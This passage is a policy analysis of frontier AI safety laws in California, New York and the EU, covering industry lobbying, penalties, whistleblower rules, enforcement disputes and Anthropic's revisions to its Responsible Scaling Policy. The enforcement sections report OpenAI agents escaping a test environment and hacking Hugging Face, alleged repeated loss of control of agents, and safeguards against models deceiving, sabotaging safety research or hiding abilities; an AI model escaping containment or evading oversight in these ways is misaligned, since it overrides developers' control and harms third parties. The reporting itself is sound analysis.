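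### Pressure on New York

Companies and investors spent openly against the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. In December of that year, The Verge reported that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, had spent tens of thousands of dollars on online ads against the bill.

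Leading the Future had far more money. It is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it said it would target Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. The next month it released an advertisement accusing the act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules". Because the primary was many months away, Lapowsky suggested that the advertisement might also have been meant for Hochul, who had until 20 December to sign or veto the bill.

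Brockman's donations are not a statement of OpenAI's position, but the San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both lobbied Hochul to align the bill with SB 53, which her draft did.

It is less clear whether the lobbying caused the rewrite. One person who had seen Hochul's edits and was unhappy with them offered a guess, telling Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations had no effect on government decisions, though any governor's office would be expected to say so. Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for Hochul. Her edits also did not simply follow the industry's requests, since Tech:NYC had preferred some of the original bill's language. President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws, which gave her a reason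 to match California's law so that neither state would face a challenge alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic came round to New York's bill once its text closely matched California's. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that both companies expressed support to the New York Times after Hochul signed it. OpenAI's Lehane still preferred a national standard, but called the pairing of New York with California "a big step in the right direction". Four months earlier he had asked California to let companies satisfy its rules by signing up to another jurisdiction's. By December OpenAI had to comply with SB 53 anyway, and New York's near copy added little to its obligations.

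### Europe, where companies could decline

TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU before the AI Act was final, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. The final Act does not treat them as high-risk in themselves and gives general-purpose models their own, mostly lighter, duties. Other large companies had also lobbied for lighter rules, so the result can't be credited to OpenAI alone.

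During the drafting of the Code, providers could argue for changes in their workshops with the chairs. There is fairly strong evidence that complaints led the drafters to drop a rule requiring companies to send their internal risk reports to the AI Office, but the drafters did not name who had complained.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced in July 2025, once the Code was final, that they would sign it. Anthropic described the Code as consistent with the transparency and safety practices it had long supported. Google also signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Code and the Act could slow AI in Europe, and objected to departures from copyright law and to requirements that might expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited legal uncertainty and measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

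xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that its copyright rules overreached. That choice is revealing, because the safety chapter has far more requirements than the other two. For xAI, at least, disclosing information about models and respecting copyright seem to have been harder to accept than managing catastrophic risk. Meta still had to comply with the Act, but it kept the freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

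### Experts who changed employers

Some people who advised governments on these rules have since joined the companies. Cuéllar became Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer. According to the author notes to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services.

According to the notes, all three did their work on the report before moving. Cuéllar had also helped lead Newsom's expert group. The timing doesn't rule out that the hope of a later job softened an adviser's views, even if nobody intended it. But the expert group wanted third-party assessment and broad whistleblower protection, both of which the legislature weakened or dropped. Those positions suggest that its leaders weren't trying to please the companies.

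### Why a leader might support a law about its own practices

Anthropic has explained its lobbying as a matter of conviction, saying that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and the law has to supply them. If that is its real motive, Anthropic should ask for duties that would burden it, and keep asking when it gains nothing by doing so. Its proposal for liability after a catastrophe would have exposed Anthropic as much as any other developer. Its favourable letter to Newsom also made a veto slightly harder to justify while its competitors were lobbying against the bill. Its endorsement of SB 53 is weaker evidence, because by its own account the bill mostly required what it already did, and it did not use the endorsement to ask again for the liability rule.

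Some critics suspect that the leading developers want to burden their competitors with regulation. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a leading firm can profit from a rule that raises costs across its industry, including its own. If the firm sells q units at price p with an average cost of c, its profit is (p − c) × q. When the rule leads rivals to raise prices or produce less, the market price rises by Δp, while the leader's average cost rises by Δc. If the leader keeps selling the same quantity, its profit changes by (Δp − Δc) × q, so it gains whenever the price rises by more than its average cost.

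For example, a firm selling 100 units at $10 with an average cost of $6 makes $400. If a rule adds 10 cents to its unit cost but raises the market price by 30 cents, it makes $420.

Codifying a developer's existing practice would probably do little to increase its profits by raising rivals' costs. A company that already publishes a framework and system cards would have almost no new costs, so almost any rise in price would be profit, but prices would probably barely rise. Publishing a framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and developers with more than $500 million in revenue can easily pay for it. The rule would raise rivals' costs noticeably only if it forced them to delay models or buy expensive safeguards, and SB 53 lets each developer decide how much of that to promise.

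The companies' requests don't fit the theory well either. A firm trying to burden its rivals should want the law to cover small developers, since a fixed cost is hardest for them to bear. In 2024 Anthropic asked that a state agency be allowed to raise SB 1047's coverage threshold, and it later praised SB 53's exemptions for startups. OpenAI also asked California to exempt smaller developers.

Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in startups, had argued that SB 1047 would protect the market leaders from competition. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that no Big Tech company publicly supported the bill and that Google opposed it unless amended. This doesn't prove that the bill would have been harmless to startups, but it would be odd if those companies stood to gain such protection.

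A weaker version of the theory still holds. Anthropic said publicly that it feared being undercut by developers that spent less on safety. That fear gives a company a commercial reason to want its practices made compulsory, even if the law never raises prices. This motive is compatible with sincere concern about safety, because a company that believes its safeguards are necessary will also want to stop competitors from gaining an advantage by omitting them.

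The remaining explanation is that companies support a mild law to forestall a stricter one. On this view, they should offer support when a tougher text is close to passing, and they should try to make the mild law a ceiling. New York fits closely. OpenAI lobbied for California's text while a stricter bill was on Hochul's desk, and publicly welcomed the act once she had agreed to changes that brought it close to that text. The deemed-compliance letter fits too, since OpenAI was asking to replace whatever California was about to require with commitments it had already made. Meta praised SB 53 after Newsom had signed it, when opposition could no longer stop it and praise might help to keep other states from going further.

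Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is harder to explain as an attempt to forestall stricter law. It could have joined the successful campaign for a veto, but it told the governor that a bill with mandatory audits, which it had criticised, would probably do more good than harm. Its support for SB 53 is consistent with both conviction and forestalling, because the bill was milder than SB 1047 and Anthropic preferred it for reasons it had stated a year before. Nothing it did in 2025 shows which motive it had. A request for stricter rules when no stricter bill is pending would be better evidence of conviction, and the companies' 2026 proposals for national law come closer to that.

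## What the laws require of rivals, and how they are enforced

Whatever the leading developers wanted from these laws, the effect on rivals depends on which companies the laws cover and what happens to those that ignore them. California, New York and the EU differ a good deal on both.

### How a company's own plan becomes a legal duty

In California, a large frontier developer writes and publishes its own safety framework. The state doesn't approve the framework but can hold the company to it once it is published. Under the statute's penalty clause, the Attorney General can sue such a developer if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or doesn't follow its own framework (*California SB 53* (2025), in the legal database AGORA).

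If a company's framework promises outside tests before release and the company skips them, it breaks California law even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that never promised such tests can release an equally capable model without them. Promising more safety measures therefore creates more legal risk, which is a reason to promise little.

SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. It makes no such exception for a company that departs from its framework, although a minor departure should bring a smaller penalty because the amount depends on severity.

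A developer can also weaken its framework and release a model the next day. It has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so an unpublished version could arguably govern the release for a few weeks. The transparency report limits this, because the developer must publish it by the day of release and include a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework.

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave this general type of rule its name. Such a rule makes each firm study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and carry out the plan. One of the paper's examples is food safety, where processors have to work out where contamination could get in and then monitor those points. Regulators can instead tell firms which equipment or methods to use, or set a result, such as a limit on emissions, and let firms choose the method.

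Coglianese and Lazer argued that the approach suits industries where firms differ widely and a regulator cannot easily measure results. Catastrophic risk from AI is hard to measure, since no test gives the probability of a disaster. But the few companies that train the largest models work in broadly similar ways, which would normally favour common rules. The better argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows which common rules would work, as Anthropic told California's legislature in 2024.

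The well-known weakness of management-based regulation is that the regulated firm sets its own standard. The firm knows more than the regulator and pays for every safeguard it promises, so it is tempted to write down what it was going to do anyway. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. That works if good practices do become established and somebody checks that companies follow them. The second condition is doubtful. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

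New York will use the same method from January 2027, with a dedicated office to read companies' submissions. The EU gives its regulator more power over the content of the plan. Article 55 of the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object if a company's plan is too weak, as well as if the company doesn't follow it.

### Three developers and what they owe

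A developer that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had revenue of $600 million last year is a large frontier developer in California. It must meet every requirement of SB 53, including a framework, a transparency report with the four risk summaries, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, incident reports and an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff. If it also operates in New York, it must register there, pay its share of the new office's costs and report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. In the EU, its model was trained with 20 times the computation at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The developer must therefore notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents, whether or not it signs the Code of Practice.

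If the same developer has revenue of $300 million, California does not require a framework, risk summaries or reports on internal use. The developer must still publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who go to the authorities. New York's amended act uses the same $500 million revenue threshold.

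SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, which weakens these lighter duties. A company with $300 million in revenue that concealed an incident would break the law but seems to face no penalty under the act. The Attorney General might still sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that violate other statutes. That argument is plausible because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place, but a court would have to accept it.

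In the EU, a smaller developer has the same obligations as a larger one because Article 55 has no revenue test. The revenue exemption therefore matters most to a developer that sells only in the United States.

SB 53 also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a small AI laboratory with a rich parent is covered. xAI could not avoid the heavier duties by pointing to its own sales alone, since Elon Musk also controls SpaceX. However, the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the heavier duties apply to a fast-growing company only after a delay. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Had SB 53 applied in 2025, Anthropic would probably have been exempt from publishing a framework. A rival growing as quickly could now spend most of a year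 at the frontier before it had to publish one.

The third case is a foreign company with $2 billion in revenue that publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. SB 53 has no exemption for foreign companies or for open weights, and it defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify. If the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company has the same duties as an American developer of its size. Collecting a penalty would be difficult, because the Attorney General would have to persuade a California court that the court has authority over the company, and then find assets to collect from. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It probably covers a free download that New Yorkers use, but the state would have the same trouble collecting.

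The AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, in which case a foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's strongest power is to order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It cannot retrieve copies people have already downloaded, so for open-weight models this power works only before release or on later versions.

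Many open models may fall below the state thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is at five times the EU threshold but only half the state one. SB 53 counts the computing that a developer itself uses, including later fine-tuning, but apparently not the computing used to train a larger model whose outputs the developer's model learned from. A company could therefore distil a very capable model with little computing of its own and have no obligations under SB 53. New York's June 2025 bill tried to close this gap.

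### What the companies had done before, and what they publish now

Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. The table covers the most likely ones and the leading Chinese developers. Its last column comes from the European Commission's list of signatories as of September 2026.

| Company | Framework before SB 53 took effect | Separate document for SB 53 | Code of Practice |
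|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RSP, 2023 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Signed |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Signed |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Meta | Yes, 2025 | Unconfirmed | Not signed |
| xAI | Yes, 2025 | Unconfirmed | Safety and security chapter only |
| Microsoft | Yes, 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
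| Amazon | Yes, 2025 | Unconfirmed | Signed |
| Leading Chinese developers | None on METR's December 2025 list | Unconfirmed | Not signed |

An unconfirmed entry is not evidence that a company broke the law. SB 53 does not require a separate document, so a company can use its existing framework if it covers the ten topics. The law may not apply to some of these companies, because that depends on how much computing they used for their largest model, which developers seldom publish.

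All seven American companies already had a framework, but dropping it would now break the law under SB 53. The law probably matters most to Meta and xAI. Meta has not signed the Code, so SB 53 is the clearest legal rule requiring it to have a framework and follow it. xAI had drawn criticism for disclosing little about its safety testing, and it must now publish a risk summary with each new frontier model.

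Mistral AI and IBM have both signed the Code, although by December 2025 they had still not published the frameworks they promised in the Seoul commitments. If either provides a model with systemic risk, it will have to write a Safety and Security Framework and send it to the AI Office.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers by their abilities in each area and describes safeguards, protection of model weights and incident response. Anthropic says much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years, and it keeps the framework separate from its voluntary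 RSP.

The company also argued that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is accurate, but a developer can still abandon a commitment if it announces the change and gives a reason.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, five months after the law took effect. Before that, it had to publicly defend its compliance in a dispute over its older Preparedness Framework.

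### Penalties against company size

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July. That figure is unaudited and projects a recent period over a whole year. On that basis, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.0015% of annual revenue, or about eight minutes' revenue.

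A company deciding whether to skip a promised safeguard would compare the penalty with the cost of delay. If a new model raised revenue by 1%, a developer of that size would earn about $1.8 million more each day. Even if it was certain to be caught, it would lose more from one day's delay than from the largest fine for a single violation.

The AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $65 billion, 3% is about $1.95 billion. To reach the same sum under SB 53, California would have to prove 1,950 violations at the maximum penalty of $1 million each. SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A court might treat an unsafe release as one violation, or as several if the company also misdescribed it in the transparency report.

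The European figure needs correcting because the Act bases fines on turnover in the preceding financial year, not on the current run rate. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would be based on its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, so the ceiling would be about $138 million. A fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, and the Financial Express reports $16.29 billion for the first half of that year. European fines therefore lag well behind the size of a fast-growing company, but even the lower ceiling is about 138 times California's.

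The maximum European fine can take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. For a developer with $600 million in annual revenue, the maximum is about $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For one with $300 million, 3% of revenue would be only $9 million, so the €15 million limit applies instead. That is more than 5% of the developer's annual revenue, while California's act has no penalty for a company of that size.

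A proven breach of SB 53 could bring a fine. It would also embarrass the company in front of customers and investors, and people harmed by a model might cite the breach in a lawsuit. All of these consequences depend on somebody finding the breach.

### Who can report a breach

Outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its published system card, but they cannot see whether the company skipped a test or managers ignored a warning. The state depends mostly on employees to report these problems.

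SB 53 strongly protects the employees it covers. A company may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An employee who sues needs to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and it can make the company pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. These protections are the only part of SB 53 that private individuals can enforce themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

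Critics say few people qualify for the act's whistleblower protections, because it covers only employees with certain safety duties. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

The word "illusion" is a little too strong, because other employees who report a breach of the act can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. But that law may not help an engineer on a product team who reports a serious hazard that the company's framework never mentioned, because the report exposes no violation. A weak framework therefore reduces both the safeguards a company must keep and the breaches its employees can report.

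### The first allegation under SB 53

The first public allegation of a violation came within six weeks of California's law taking effect and relied entirely on published documents. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that this was the first model OpenAI had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

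OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, answered that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public tests of autonomous work, and that the company should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

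The dispute depended on two questions, the first of which was what the framework meant. OpenAI's position here was awkward because it explained an unclear promise in the same document that announced the release, so it was interpreting its own legal duty when it had most to gain from a lenient reading. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A California court might treat a framework the same way, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

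The other question, which matters only if OpenAI's reading is right, was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on substitute measures and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. A court that accepted OpenAI's reading would still have to decide how much evidence a company needs before concluding that a safeguard is unnecessary. OpenAI had no reason to settle that in advance when it wrote the framework. The case shows why it matters how much detail a framework must contain. Singer and colleagues' Carnegie report, *Trust but Verify*, lists this among the choices California faces in putting the law into practice.

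The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty is publicly known to have followed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called a violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The allegation could also be read as a sign that the law was working, because a year earlier OpenAI would have had no legal obligation to answer it.

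### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). His first prominent target was xAI, over sexualised images that its chatbot Grok had produced, an issue unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The larger case concerns OpenAI, whose agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The hack appears to have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty. The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on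 OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite having evidence that its controls were inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face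 Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

Two of those allegations, misleading statements about safety and disregard for the company's own policies, closely match what SB 53 penalises. Bonta probably chose the older laws because the state mainly wants an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and SB 53 provides for fines but does not let the Attorney General seek such an order. SB 53 may still matter later in the case, since an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another statute.

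Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the companies has a realistic plan to prevent harm from systems it doesn't fully understand. The groups could not have sued under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can recover its penalties. The complaint also treats the companies as equally at fault, regardless of how strict their frameworks are. If courts accept that theory, a developer will gain little legal protection from having a stricter framework than its rivals.

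### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. Its requests for information are now binding. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks or take a model off the market. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission need not announce its requests, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that it isn't watching closely.

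The power to demand information may prove more important than the fines for unsafe conduct. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. SB 53 contains no penalty for refusing to cooperate with an investigation, so the state has to go to court to get more. Under the AI Act, a provider that refuses a request for information or gives a misleading answer faces the same 3% ceiling on fines as one that breaks the safety rules.

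## Commitments the laws left to each company

California's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its legal framework, and the European Commission can object to a framework that is too weak. Neither can enforce a company's promise if no law adopted it and the company keeps it out of its legal documents. Lawmakers left out or softened three demanding promises from the early company policies: to pause when safeguards were not ready, to decide in advance which abilities would trigger which safeguards, and to protect model weights from hostile states.

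Anthropic went furthest on all three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic also planned to protect future models with security comparable to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), which is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights.

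| Company promise | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training or release until safeguards are ready | Required only if the developer's own framework promises it | Same as SB 53, although the June 2025 bill would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk | A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, by its own test |
| Fixed capability thresholds with named safeguards | The framework must describe thresholds and safeguards, but the developer chooses them | Same as SB 53 | Measurable tiers for four compulsory risks, with safeguards for each, at levels the company chooses |
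| Security against state-level attackers | The framework must describe how the developer secures its weights, with no minimum | Same as SB 53 | A minimum that covers insiders and a team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million |

The Code goes further than the state laws on every point compared, but not as far as Anthropic once did. A state intelligence service could easily spend more than €1 million on a target it valued.

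### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53, and removed the wording that implied a pause. Williams and Freund point out that the promise to pause had always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

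Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for models several steps ahead, a practice it now calls "overly rigid". Its models were close to one of the thresholds it removed. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Version 3.0 of the policy, published two weeks later, has only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and recommends the explanation rather than requiring it. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its later reports cover similar topics.

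The promises Anthropic still makes regardless of what its rivals do are more modest. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include access controls, security for the model weights, and classifiers (programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content). If a model could help a well-equipped team develop new biological weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the anonymous reporting channel for staff, and a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. Williams and Freund stress that no existing safeguards became weaker.

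Anthropic now includes SL4 security only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. For models that automate research, the argument would have to cover malicious insiders, including the developer's chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

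Anthropic's policy does promise to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of all its competitors, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at the same level can already make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. The policy promises no delay if even one careless rival is close behind, which is the situation the company says it wants to prepare for. Both promises apply only to models that pass the threshold for automated research, so a model that could help to make new biological weapons but fell short of that threshold would not trigger them.

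Version 3.0 also added two kinds of publication. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report explaining the risks its models pose, what it is doing about them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report also covers some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic must have outsiders review a report if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls public but not "hard commitments", and Anthropic grades its own progress. One goal was to become at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early.

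### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

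Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5, the standard for stopping the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". That doesn't fully support Anthropic's argument, because the security standard it moved into the recommendations is mostly SL4. Anthropic may be right that SL4 is too costly for one company while its competitors do without it, but RAND's judgement is about technical feasibility, not competition.

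Another reason Williams and Freund report is that a company has an incentive not to notice it has reached a threshold if that would mean an expensive upgrade or a pause. This is persuasive, but it applies to every rule where a company judges its own compliance, and it could equally support having someone else judge.

### The revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and none of the revisions restored the pause. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company could take cautious steps the policy did not require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that passage, in which the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This is a statement of intent, and outsiders could not show that Anthropic had failed to consider a pause strongly enough.

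Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tightened oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new biological weapons. A model used to reach it if it could "significantly help" a capable team, but now it must be able to substitute for experts of whom only a few hundred exist. Anthropic says the new wording fits the threat better, though the new threshold also looks harder to reach.

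Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not cross the threshold for automated research if AI tools sped up its work dramatically but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. One way of crossing the threshold now requires roughly double the fastest rate of sustained progress seen before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be a substantial cause. Anthropic wrote this definition and will decide when a model meets it. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought AI itself explained much of the change. Their measure covers only one kind of task and uses a baseline from a year ago, but it is close enough to Anthropic's to show why the definition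 matters.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if the work was not ready. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had raised the standards it must meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

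SB 53 did not require this. Anthropic had dropped a promise to pause and then, nine months later, chosen to delay. The delay is evidence against the view that only the promise would ever make the company hold back, but it is a weaker safeguard than the promise because Anthropic can end it whenever it is satisfied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely.

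### Why SB 53 did not prevent the change

SB 53 lets a developer change its required safety framework at any time if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the statute does not say what makes a justification adequate. New York copied California's framework requirement. The EU Code is slightly stricter, because a signatory that weakens its framework must still be able to defend it to the AI Office as state-of-the-art.

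Anthropic published version 3.0 of the RSP, with a long explanation, on the day the policy took effect. That would have satisfied California's rule if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework. Anthropic's own rules are stricter on timing, since they require publication on or before the effective date, and they also require the board's approval.

But Anthropic's legal framework was a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote in December 2025. The RSP gives a reason for keeping the two apart. It uses "catastrophic risk" for the very worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 defines the term by specific and much lower thresholds of harm. Version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological risks from the RSP, along with its references to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all of them, so the legal document now covers a wider range of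 risks than the voluntary one.

Another, less flattering reason to have two documents is to limit legal risk. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of the RSP. It had finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The next version of the policy lengthened the testing interval and dropped the sixfold figure. Had these commitments been in a framework covered by SB 53, each lapse could have violated California law. A cautious lawyer would advise any company to keep exact numbers out of the legal document and put them, if anywhere, in the voluntary one.

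Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its RSP and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The same blogger's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says Anthropic has shown that it will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". The second complaint is a little unfair to Anthropic, which announced the split openly, and OpenAI now has a separate legal document too. It is a better criticism of the statute, which requires a framework but does not require it to be the one the company actually uses to make decisions.

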